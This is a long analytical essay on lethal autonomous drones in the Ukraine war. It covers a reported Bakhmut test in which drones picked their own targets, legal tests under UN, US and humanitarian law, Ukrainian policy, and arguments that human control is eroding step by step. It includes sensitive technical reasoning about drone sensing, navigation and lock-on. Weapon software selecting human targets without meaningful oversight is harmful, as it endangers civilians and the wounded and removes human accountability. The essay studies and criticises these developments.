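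It is also unclear why the project stopped. Kokhanovskyy blames the existing restrictions, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*. An academic cited in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) concluded instead that the test must have shown that drones fight better with people in the loop. That is at least plausible, since there are results for no more than three of the ten drones.

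### What "everything it sees" could mean

Kokhanovskyy's words fit several designs. The software might have carried a model trained to find people and vehicles, or it might have been much cruder and attacked anything that moved or was warmer than the ground. A heat detector is easy to build, but it would also send a drone into a campfire, a stray dog or an already destroyed truck.

The boundary of the area is just as uncertain, and it may matter more. If the drones had satellite navigation, the crew could have drawn a box on a map and programmed them to stay inside it, but jamming around Bakhmut often made satellite navigation unreliable. A simpler method is to fly the drone on a compass heading for ten minutes and assume that it has arrived. But a drone that doesn't correct for a crosswind of three metres a second drifts 1.8 kilometres in that time, on a flight of only three to five kilometres,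 and could start its search over the wrong trench or over a village.

Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert, says in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* that such a mode poses no risk to friendly forces because it activates well beyond Ukrainian positions. That is true only if the drone can determine its own location. Svitan also describes "Terminator" as software that takes over when a drone loses communication, whereas Kokhanovskyy describes a switch planned from the start. If Svitan's description is right, a crew might launch a piloted drone that starts hunting for targets on its own because of jamming.

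### The clearest case under the three tests

On Kokhanovskyy's account, the test mission falls under paragraph 25 of the UN report because the drones chose their own targets from a nearly unlimited class. Smith writes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the human no longer decides whether to attack a specific person or vehicle, only that the machine may attack anything it identifies "inside this box".

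Kokhanovskyy spoke of everything that "will be found" in the area, which includes people nobody had found yet. The unit could argue that it had still chosen a specific group, namely the Russians in that sector, but this would be a good answer only if scouts had found a particular squad in a trench and the unit had sent the ten drones after it.

If the drones attacked anything warm, the unit could also argue that they did not "identify" targets, since the meaning of that word is disputed, but this would imply that the drones were too crude to count as autonomous weapons.

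Under the US directive, the drones would count as autonomous weapons operating without human supervision. They would have needed senior approval and a built-in way to break off the attack. Calling the mission a test does little to change this, because there were real people on the ground.

A commander who knew enough about the area could have kept meaningful human control even without a link. The Bakhmut unit may have watched its chosen area for hours and known that only Russian soldiers were there. Smith stresses that machine-selected attacks are easier to justify on an emptied stretch of front than in a city. But if any residents of Chasiv Yar were still sheltering in cellars nearby, the software could have misidentified one of them fetching water as a soldier.

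Even if the area contained only soldiers, the commander couldn't know before launch that each of them would still be a lawful target when a drone found him. That is the main reason the mission, as reported, fails the test, and why it would fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### The wounded and the surrendering

A soldier can stop being a lawful target in a second, while a tank generally remains one until it is destroyed or captured. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on a person who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because he has clearly shown that he wants to surrender or is too badly wounded to defend himself. He loses that protection if he fights on or tries to escape. Medics are also protected, as long as they stick to medical work.

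A drone's first difficulty is seeing any of this. A camera 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, pointing straight down from 50 metres, covers a strip 100 metres across. In that picture, a man lying on the ground is about 12 pixels long, and a medic's ten-centimetre-wide armband is less than one pixel wide. From ten metres up, the man is 58 pixels long and the armband about three wide. The picture from that height is good enough to show raised hands, but a drone diving at 20 metres a second hits the ground half a second later.

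A better camera would help more with recognizing surrendering soldiers than wounded ones. Soldiers who hear a drone drop flat and keep still, so they can look like unconscious men. A person might tell them apart by watching for several minutes, looking for blood or a dropped rifle, or seeing whether a comrade is dragging the man away. Software could be trained to recognize such signs, but it would need many labelled examples of wounded men, and Russian soldiers would learn to imitate any signs that kept it from attacking.

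Surrender also needs someone to accept it. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone's camera that he wanted to surrender, and the drone's crew guided him to Ukrainian lines. Nobody would have been watching through one of Kokhanovskyy's drones. At best, the software would have recognised that he was surrendering and flown on, and the next of the ten drones would have had to recognise it too.

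Defenders of such weapons can point to artillery. A gun crew shelling a trench can't see who in it is wounded, and the law doesn't require the crew to stop firing for that reason alone. Ten small drones would probably also kill fewer bystanders than an hour of shelling. But the crew fires at a place where it has reason to think there are enemy fighters, while a searching drone selects one person through its camera and flies into him. A shell aimed at the trench would probably miss a wounded man lying in a ditch away from the fighting, whereas the drone would search for targets like him.

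The protocol's wording makes this a hard problem for the unit, because it protects a man who is recognised as out of the fight and also one who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. A commander could say that no one recognised him because no one could see him, but that is a poor excuse if the commander chose to launch without a video link. The law isn't explicit about whether the test is what a pilot with a camera would have noticed or what the software could notice, so a court would have to decide.

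### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A similar claim about Libya made headlines in 2021. The UN's Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country, reported that in 2020 forces allied with the Tripoli government had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, had hunted these troops down. It said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link and had a "fire, forget and find" capability.

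The panel described what the weapon was programmed to do. It did not describe an attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or name anyone the drone had killed. Many newspapers nevertheless took the description to mean that an autonomous drone had killed someone. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone can't select a target and attack unless an operator presses a button. Whether the drone chose its own targets hardly mattered for the panel's purposes, because bringing a Kargu-2 into Libya breached the embargo whichever mode its crew used.

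The Bakhmut claim is more specific than the Libya claim because it includes the number of drones and deaths, and a manufacturer is making it rather than denying it. But the UN panel could show that the weapon had been in Libya, whereas nobody has produced any part of the ten quadcopters.

### Proving which mode a drone was in

Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, warns in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that drones flying without a link to an operator may leave few operator logs or video recordings. In the Bakhmut account, the lack of a link would make the drones autonomous, and it is also why there is no film of what they did.

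Wreckage can provide some of the missing evidence. A Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that specialists examined the remains and concluded that the drone had chosen its target in the last part of its flight. Investigators had found small Nvidia computers and no remote-control antennas in wrecks of Russian drones. One computer held unencrypted terrain images and code listing the kinds of object the software was trained to recognise and attack.

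That is far better evidence than anyone has offered for Bakhmut. A drone with no antenna or fibre-optic cable can't have had a pilot at the end of its flight, and the code shows what it could look for. Neither the missing hardware nor the code shows what people chose before launch, and in this case they seem to have chosen a good deal. Operators reportedly sent the drone to a particular petrol station to find a propane tank, and it blew up after failing to get round a building.

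Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Under paragraph 25, however, the attack may not count as autonomous. That depends on the drone's instructions, which may not be clear from the wreckage. The attack would count if the planners had told the drone to hit any propane tank it came across. It would not count if they had picked out the tanks at that station, because they would have determined a specific group of targets and the drone would only have found its way to one of them.

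To determine whether the drone tested near Bakhmut was an autonomous weapon, an investigator would need to examine the order for the mission as well as the drone. That would include the area and time limit the unit set, any pictures it took before launch, and the list of targets the software was set to attack. The unit may still have all of these, but no published account identifies the unit.

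## What Ukraine has said and promised about human control

At the London event where Kokhanovskyy described the Bakhmut test, officials said that people make the final decision in attacks planned with AI, but nobody can enforce such a remark. Kokhanovskyy complained about a Ukrainian restriction on autonomous attacks. It is unclear whether that restriction is a statute, which a court could enforce, a military order or just a general understanding.

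| Form | What Ukraine has | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty law | Additional Protocol I, including the duty to review new weapons | Ukraine could withdraw, but a withdrawal during the war would take effect only after the war ends |
| National law | No definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS did its research | Parliament could pass one |
| Political commitments | A US-led declaration on military AI and several summit documents | The government could stop following them without breaking any law |
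| Military policy | The Azov corps's rule that the operator decides | Commanders could change the rule |
| Officials' remarks | Ukraine is not building fully autonomous weapons, and a human keeps the final decision | Officials could simply say something else |

The most specific promises that a person will decide are in the last two rows, which are also the easiest to change.

### A word without a definition

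CSIS found that Ukraine had no law or policy defining "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system". Most of that research dates from 2024, so the government may have adopted a definition since, but officials don't mention one in the 2026 remarks discussed below.

Calling any uncrewed machine "autonomous" can make an operation sound more automated than it was. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without infantry. CSIS calls this Ukraine's first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines by remote control.

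The Ukrainian officers and officials whom CSIS interviewed broadly agreed that they wanted to take soldiers out of direct combat and automate whatever they usefully could, with "human input limited to engagement decisions". They had not turned this aim into a written strategy. CSIS thought the human role might later shift towards higher-level supervision.

A promise about autonomous weapons is hard to check without a definition of the term. A commander who wants to turn on a drone's search mode can't look up whether that makes the drone an autonomous weapon, or who would then have to approve its use.

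### What officials said in 2026

Danylo Tsvok heads the Defense AI Center A1, which Ukraine's defence ministry set up in March 2026. In an Associated Press interview carried by NDTV in April, he said the work was "not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield". According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*, he has also denied that Ukraine builds fully autonomous weapons and stressed that people make the final decision.

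That is the closest a Ukrainian official has come to declaring a limit, but the article paraphrases him, and the exact words would matter. "Fully autonomous" might mean a drone that does everything from take-off to damage assessment, like the one-button drone that a developer described to the BBC. Under that definition, a crew could launch a less capable drone to attack any lorry on a stretch of road, and Tsvok could still truthfully say that it wasn't fully autonomous, even though paragraph 25 would cover the attack.

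"The final call" is just as ambiguous. With a lock-on drone, it naturally means the operator's choice of target, such as a truck. With ten drones flying to a trench without a link to an operator, it could mean the order to launch, and then even the Bakhmut mission would have been consistent with the promise. Tsvok probably means the choice of target, because the same article describes AI in gun turrets that an operator fires by remote control.

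His statement also leaves open what private companies may develop. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who is not a Ukrainian official, told GZERO Media that the government wanted to comply with international law, but that its attitude inside the country was "we won't stop anyone from developing autonomous weapons".

Bondar also explained why people still confirm targets. Recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but those involved decided that they couldn't delegate such decisions to a machine. She called this a safety measure more than an ethical position. That affects how long the practice will last, because more accurate software would weaken the safety reason but not an ethical objection to machines deciding to kill people.

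Kyrylo Budanov, a former intelligence chief who heads the Presidential Office, sounded much keener on autonomy at the Kyiv Security Forum on 23 April 2026. The President of Ukraine's *Kyrylo Budanov Discussed Negotiations, Drone Technologies, and the Impact of Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), an account from his own office, reports him saying that Ukraine already had drones that could identify targets and manoeuvre independently, and that it needed to scale up the technology. Euromaidan Press' *A surprise for the enemy* (2026) reports that he wrote on Telegram afterwards that "the next stage is full integration of artificial intelligence" and that the new systems would not need continuous control by an operator. RBC-Ukraine reports that in May he said "smart" autonomous drones would inevitably fight the wars of the near future, and that Ukraine had prototypes.

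Budanov and Tsvok don't quite contradict each other. A drone could identify a target and manoeuvre towards it, then wait for an operator to approve the attack. According to the Kyiv Security Forum, Budanov also asked for new ways of transmitting control signals, which suggests he didn't want to do without operators altogether. But a drone that doesn't need continuous control might finish an attack on its own after losing its link. Neither Budanov's office nor Euromaidan Press reports any promise from him that a person would still choose the target.

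The most concrete rule was set lower in the hierarchy, by the Azov corps, whose policy leaves the decision to the operator. The policy covers only that corps, and other units may have different rules or none.

### Votes and declarations

Ukraine has been more willing to support general principles for military AI than resolutions on autonomous weapons. It abstained on 2 December 2024 when the UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the roll call. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution, while the United States voted in favour. The resolution led to the May 2025 consultation in which diplomats argued over the word "identify".

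The roll call doesn't include reasons for the votes. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, all NATO members on the alliance's eastern edge, abstained too, which suggests that they and Ukraine may have worried about limiting their options against Russia. That can't explain every abstention, because China, India and Israel also abstained.

Ukraine's position in 2025 is less clear. The Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a new resolution on 6 November, but the United Nations record shows no vote or abstention by Ukraine, which had voted on a nuclear test ban resolution six days earlier. Of the five NATO members, Poland abstained again and the other four voted in favour. Ukraine did not co-sponsor the resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

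The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) does not list Ukraine among the opponents or abstainers, so Ukraine either voted in favour or did not vote. Its delegation did vote on resolutions about outer space at the same meeting.

Ukraine has said considerably more about military AI in general. It co-sponsored a separate resolution on it, which the Assembly adopted three weeks after the December 2024 abstention. In the written submission that followed in 2025, Ukraine listed its other commitments, including the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in The Hague in 2023.

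That declaration, which is not legally binding, asks governments to review the legality of military AI, test it properly, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, so Ukraine could endorse it and still allow a search mode.

In the submission, Ukraine warned that competition over military AI could produce "fully autonomous weapon systems operating without human intervention", and that relying too much on AI could cause people to lose control of critical military processes. It added that rushing weapons with poor target identification into service could increase civilian casualties. These are campaigners' main objections, but Ukraine presented them as risks to international peace and did not promise to avoid such weapons itself.

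There is little evidence of Ukraine's position in the Geneva talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, says that Ukraine was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol, or willingness to discuss one, in November 2026. The claim covers European and NATO states as a group, but the summary also names Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law. Ukraine's position may have shifted somewhat since it abstained in 2024, but a willingness to discuss a protocol doesn't show which limits it would accept.

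### The duty to review new weapons

Ukraine has a legal duty that applies before any drone reaches the front. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Russia, also a party to the protocol, has the same duty. Each state does its own reviews, and the article doesn't prescribe a procedure or require states to publish the results.

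A reviewer assessing a drone that searches a road for military lorries would first check for a specific ban and find none. The harder task is to decide whether troops can direct the drone at lawful targets where they expect to use it. To do that, the reviewer needs to know how often the software mistakes civilian lorries for military ones and how many civilians use the road.

A reviewer could approve the drone with conditions, such as that it is used only on roads closed to civilians or that an operator confirms each lorry. A review could therefore set a rule on human control even though Ukraine has no definition of an autonomous weapon.

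The way Ukraine equips its forces makes such reviews difficult. CSIS reports that Ukraine codifies guidance modules as separate items, in line with NATO standards, so that the military can buy them faster. Codification enters a product in the official catalogue, but it isn't a legal review. Soldiers can fit the same module to a small FPV drone or to one that flies 200 kilometres, and a reviewer who studied only the FPV drone would learn little about civilian traffic far behind the front. Azov's technicians also rebuild drones after delivery, and a software update can add a search mode without changing any hardware. Such an update changes a weapon more than a new motor does, so it should require a new review.

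Ukraine's submission does not describe how the country reviews its weapons. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so the omission is not evidence that Ukraine doesn't conduct them. The ministry could explain who conducts the reviews and whether software updates require review without revealing anything about a particular drone.

If the Bakhmut test happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, a review should have come first, because the unit sent the drones to attack people, even if it regarded the flight as an experiment.

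### Self-defence and the case against early limits

In its submission, Ukraine says that it develops and uses military AI "exclusively to strengthen its defence capabilities" under the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Tsvok calls AI an "asymmetric response to the enemy's numerical advantage" on the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's website. He has also argued that democracies that fail to invest in such technology risk losing the ability to defend themselves, according to Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026). Budanov's argument is more tactical. He thinks both armies have reached the limits of present methods of controlling drones, so building more of the same drones will not solve the problem.

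A case against early limits is easy to construct from what the officials say, though they don't make it explicitly, and the submission lists the lack of an international framework for controlling the spread of AI weapons as a risk. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and needs each of them to do more. Russia is building similar tools, as the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia showed, and Ukraine could not verify that Russian crews kept a search mode switched off. A limit that only Ukraine obeyed would leave it weaker without protecting anyone from Russian drones.

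Russia's behaviour in Geneva strengthens that case. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final text. If other governments now write a treaty outside the convention, Russia will probably stay out. Ukraine was in the same position when it joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and Russia did not. In June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw from that treaty.

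Self-defence can't support the whole argument, though. It gives a country the right to fight back, but the rules on how to fight apply equally to both sides. A driver whom a drone mistakes for a soldier has the same protection whichever army launched it. Euromaidan Press quotes Budanov as saying at the forum that "international law does not work without force", but he was talking about Ukraine's strength in negotiations, not its duties in combat.

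What Ukraine would lose under a limit also depends on what the limit covers. A ban on drones that choose people as targets on their own would still allow lock-on, interceptors and any strike in which an operator picks the target. If a human does keep the final decision, as Tsvok says, Ukraine would give up very little that it uses today. It would mainly give up a future option, which Budanov may want to keep.

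Ukraine has practical reasons to want some limits, since its soldiers are often close to the targets and the people in occupied territory are mostly its own citizens. It could begin with an internal order, like the US directive, that requires senior approval before a unit turns on a search mode. Such an order wouldn't need Russia's agreement, and Kyiv could relax it far more easily than it could leave a treaty.

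## Whether the human role is shrinking step by step

The erosion argument is that small changes, each within the definitions, together leave people deciding much less than they used to. In Ukrainian drones, software first took over the steering, then began pointing out objects, and it may let one person handle more drones at once. None of these changes makes a drone an autonomous weapon. An order requiring senior approval for a search mode, the last change in the series, would not cover the earlier ones.

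Five measures cover most of what critics mean by a shrinking human role: how specific the human choice is, how long before impact a person makes it, whether anyone can reverse it, how many weapons one person handles, and who first proposes the target. Their claim is true if ordinary attacks in late 2026 show less human control than those in 2023 on most of these measures. A single secret test or a feature that crews leave switched off can't establish that.

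### From manual flight to a search for any lorry

Suppose a crew wants to destroy a military lorry on a road. The first row of the table describes a drone flown by hand, and in each later row software does more of the work.

| What happens | What changes | UN characterization | US directive | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot flies the drone into the lorry | Nothing yet | Outside | Probably not covered | Strong while the link holds |
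| The pilot marks the lorry and software steers the last few hundred metres | Steering | Outside | Semi-autonomous | Slightly weaker if the link fails |
| Software draws boxes around lorries and the pilot marks one | First proposal | Outside | Semi-autonomous | Weaker if the pilot checks only the label |
| One pilot accepts or rejects proposals from five drones | Time for each target | Outside | Semi-autonomous | May fail |
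| Software attacks a boxed lorry unless the pilot refuses | Approval becomes a veto | Probably inside | Autonomous | Fails unless the pilot sees well and can refuse in time |
| The drone searches the road for any military lorry, without a link | Selection | Inside | Autonomous | Depends on what the commander knows about the road |

Under the UN characterization, a drone becomes an autonomous weapon once the pilot's silence counts as consent, because a pilot who merely fails to object has not chosen the target. The US directive draws its main line at the same point, although it probably starts to apply earlier, when a drone gets lock-on. Meaningful human control has no single threshold, and it can be lost before silence counts as consent.

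Critics are right that the human role can change a lot while both classifications stay the same. If five drones each propose a target within the same half-minute, the pilot has an average of six seconds to assess each one. Both classifications would be the same if the pilot had studied a single lorry at length before approving the strike.

But an army can't reach the bottom row of the table without crossing the line into autonomous weapons. Outsiders would struggle to see this happen, since the pilot's screen might show the same boxes before and after, with one setting changed.

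The order of the rows is also partly arbitrary. The attack drone in the V-BAT trial flew for a long time without anyone touching its controls, but it was searching for one particular car. A change can weaken human control on one measure without affecting another, so each measure needs separate evidence.

### What has changed since 2023

The clearest change is in whether a person or software first points out a target. Machine vision spread from mid-2023 to follow objects that a pilot had marked, and in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still described drones equipped with it as unable to distinguish targets independently. Meanwhile, software on the ground was examining more and more video, if two defence ministry figures are comparable. One is over 50,000 streams a month in autumn 2025, and the other is over 100,000.

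By late 2026, software was proposing targets to some pilots in flight. Мартищенко's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), quotes a user who says AI can see a target a kilometre away and put a square on it when a person may not see it at all. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer had said FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. If both were right about their own equipment, the recognition distance at least doubled in about 17 months.

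The user meant this as praise, but a pilot who can't see the target can't check what is inside the square, at least until the drone gets closer. No one has published what share of strikes begin with the software proposing a target.

Target selection has changed much less in ordinary attacks. In 2025, FPV pilots still picked an object on the screen, according to the Kyiv Independent. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press in early 2026 that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". The exceptions are the disputed claims about Saker Scout in 2023, the reported mission near Bakhmut, and the drones that have hunted lorries along roads since early 2026.

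Those road hunts came sooner than some people expected. The Kyiv Independent had written that there was no chance Ukraine would soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, because they spend so long flying over Russian cities. Within months, Ukrainian units were hunting in occupied territory with shorter-range drones, though the Azov corps's policy was still to have the operator decide. The headline on Мартищенко's report suggests that some units may have gone further by October, but its phrase "without an operator" could also describe a drone that only finishes an attack on a lorry the pilot has marked.

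The time between choosing a target and hitting it has grown for some drones and shrunk for others. Average recognition range in combat grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre by 2024, so a pilot could commit to a target 50 seconds before impact instead of 15. According to the Kyiv Independent, the method in the V-BAT trial could move the choice a hundred kilometres or more further from the target, but there is no public evidence that crews have used it in combat. A pilot who controls a drone through a fibre-optic cable can keep revising the choice almost until impact. Manufacturers publish the maximum lock-on distance, but nobody publishes the distance at which crews normally lock on.

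Whether an operator can call off an attack after lock-on depends more on the connection to the drone than on the software. WhoWhatWhy describes a 2025 test in which a drone from The Fourth Law locked onto an old Lada and dived, but the operator took back control just before impact and aborted the attack to save the car for the next test. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, an April 2026 article based partly on CSIS's research, says that operators can override autonomous functions "at any time", but they can do so only while they are still connected to the drone.

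Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the government's defence technology accelerator, Brave1, said in mid-2025 that it was already working on the assumption that front-line pilots would soon have no connection to their drones, according to Euromaidan Press. If that happened, pilots could not use the override. There are no public figures on how often pilots lose the link after locking on, or how often they call off an attack while they still have it.

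There is even less evidence on how many weapons one person handles. Euromaidan Press reported in mid-2025 that human pilots struggle with more than five drones at a time. It also reported that Ukrainian forces had flown over a hundred missions with Swarmer, software that lets a group of drones decide which one strikes first and adjust if one fails. Those missions show that software can divide an attack among drones, but they don't show how many people supervised each group or who chose the targets. A National Guard developer, "Walrus", said in early 2026 that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once. This was a goal, and no later figure shows how much progress Ukraine has made toward it.

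Removing soldiers from the battlefield does not necessarily remove human control. In the assault near Lyptsi, no soldiers took part on the ground, but people steered every machine remotely. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, and The Decoder reports that the robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year.

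### Bode's argument that practice sets the standard

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks the human role began to shrink long before this war. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) suggested that autonomous weapons might shape norms through practice. Norms are shared ideas of appropriate behaviour, and they can be laws or unwritten habits.

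Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, observes that governments broadly agree that people must control the use of force but have not agreed on how much control is enough. Meanwhile, armies keep designing weapons and training crews, and each design gives the crew a certain amount of control. Over decades, that amount comes to seem appropriate. In Bode's account, this happens through the cumulative effect of many separate decisions, without anyone planning it.

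Bode's oldest example is air defence. In the 1960s, armed forces feared that crews couldn't react fast enough to low-flying missiles aimed at ships, so engineers automated more of the work. Operators became supervisors who might have nothing useful to do for long periods and then only seconds to authorise an attack. They also found it harder to understand what the system was doing. Bode's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) presents a study of 28 air defence systems, written with Tom Watts, which found that meaningful human control had diminished step by step. Her analysis draws on failures that include two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003 and the shooting down of three airliners.

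Loitering munitions add uncertainty about where and when an attack will happen. The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts examined could stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Bode thinks most loitering munitions have a latent ability to attack without approval, and that armies at war may eventually use it.

Diplomacy comes last in this account. Bode argued in a lecture that diplomats had mostly ignored the lower standard, or occasionally approved of it, and so validated it without scrutiny. The Geneva talks in September 2026 partly support her. Singapore's delegate used air defence to argue that people can't keep the capacity to act throughout an attack. Brazil's delegate understood the exclusion for chosen targets as a way to leave out fire-and-forget weapons. In both cases, weapons already in service limited what a new rule could demand. But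 the delegates argued about this openly and at length, so they can't have ignored it entirely.

Interviewed for *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Bode gave landmines as an example of a weapon that armies used for decades before governments negotiated conventions on it. The example also shows the limits of her argument, because most governments banned anti-personnel mines despite their long and routine use. She accepts that practice can be changed, and wants policymakers to choose deliberately.

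Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions "release force without human approval in the terminal stage". This description needs a qualification if a pilot has marked the target, because the pilot gave approval before the terminal stage and only a second approval is missing. Her more general warning, that a human in the loop can become "ornamental", applies better to a pilot who accepts software proposals without being able to check them.

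Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, goes further in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026. He calls the human-in-the-loop argument "nonsensical" because operators are under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. In his example, a pilot who disagrees with the software and turns out to be right has changed nothing. That seems wrong in the most important case, when the software marks an ambulance as a target and the pilot's refusal to attack could save the people inside. Hoskins is more convincing about the pressure, since a pilot who overrules the software and lets a tank escape may have to explain why, while one who follows it to a wrong target can blame the software.

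Interceptors could be a good test of Bode's theory. The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as designed to destroy Russian drones without a human approving each intercept. UNITED24 Media reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. Both reports may be accurate, since crews can verify targets even if the interceptor doesn't need them to. If crews began to skip verification during large raids and the ministry later rewrote its rules to match, that would closely fit Bode's theory, but neither has been reported.

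Practice can also create restraint before anyone writes a rule. One company left automatic fire switched off on its machine guns for fear of hitting Ukrainian troops. A false identification of a Ukrainian soldier also persuaded people to keep confirming targets themselves. Bode's theory allows for such habits, but they show that practice doesn't always lower the standard.

### The case against erosion

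Homing weapons are decades old, so how much control people have lost depends partly on which earlier weapon is used for comparison. In 2023 an engineer at Twist Robotics, a Ukrainian company, called FPV drones with AI "a poor man's Javelin", according to Euromaidan Press. The Javelin is an American anti-tank missile that steers itself to a target its gunner has chosen, and few people would say that the gunner has no control. An FPV drone flown by hand gives its operator more control than most weapons do, but it is still a fair baseline for changes since 2023 if lock-on drones are replacing drones flown by hand.

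Better aim should also mean fewer stray explosions. If 15 percent of hand-flown drones hit, between five and six miss for each one that hits. At 75 percent, one misses for every three that hit.

But better aim makes a bad choice of target more dangerous. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, each at a different target, and the pilots would have spared five of those targets if they had seen them better. With a 15 percent hit rate, the drones will on average hit fewer than one of the five. With a 75 percent rate, they will hit nearly four. The number of drones that miss also falls from 85 to 25, which could easily matter more, especially in a town. Whether better aim reduces harm overall depends on where the stray drones would have landed and how carefully the pilots choose targets, and hit rates don't measure either.

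Most of the evidence indicates that people still choose the targets. Ukraine's armed forces first bought AI-enhanced drones as such in 2024, when they bought 10,000, about half a percent of the roughly two million drones produced. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* also reported that only a small proportion of the fleet used the technology, although dozens of systems were available. Production has grown enormously since then, but most of the growth has been in drones with lock-on. "Jack", another National Guard programmer, described the technology to Euromaidan Press in early 2026 as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, still reported that AI could not fully replace the operator.

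In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard nevertheless writes that autonomous weapons cause casualties every day in this war. That is hard to reconcile with the other accounts unless Blanchard is including drones with lock-on, which are not autonomous under the UN and US tests when a pilot picks the target.

Fibre-optic drones are the best evidence that the human role won't inevitably shrink. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine came in March 2024. Interest had collapsed by June, after a company sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training and soldiers concluded that the guidance didn't work.

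Russia also had trouble with the lock-on mode of its Lancet drones around the start of that year. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers worked on fibre-optic drones at the same time, probably to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. The fibre-optic drones caused Ukraine serious difficulties from mid-2024, and a year later Ukraine was rushing to catch up in production. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that the cables had proved "far more effective than AI-based targeting". By 2026, 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used had these cables.

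Jamming was the main reason to let a drone finish its attack alone, but both armies now counter it on a large scale by controlling drones through fiber-optic cables, which keep the pilot in control. They adopted the cables because they worked, and could abandon them if they stop working. War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, reported that countermeasures against the cables were already in development.

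Cables also don't ease the shortage of pilots, and they keep pilots near the front. The Cipher Brief writes that one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Mykhailo Fedorov, now Ukraine's defence minister, wants to get operators off the battlefield. The near-term goal is to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would keep a person at the controls. The ultimate goal, according to The Cipher Brief, is full autonomy.

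### Forecasts of full autonomy

People close to the war have predicted for some time that machines will soon make more of the decisions. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, gave the best-known forecast. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports a recent warning from Zelensky.

| Who | When | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
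|---|---|---|---|
| Zaluzhnyi | Reported mid-2025 | By 2027, human involvement "fully or partially removed" from decisions to engage | Too early for the strong version; the weak one is arguably already true |
| Goncharuk | Mid-2025 | AI's direct effect on the battlefield will stay minimal for Ukraine | Looks too low after the 2026 strikes on supply roads |
| Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law | Autumn 2025 | There could be thousands of one-button autonomous systems by the end of 2026 | No public evidence of them |
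| "Walrus" | Early 2026 | Wider use of full autonomy within 18 months | Runs until about mid-2027 |
| Zelensky | October 2026 | AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 | Too early |

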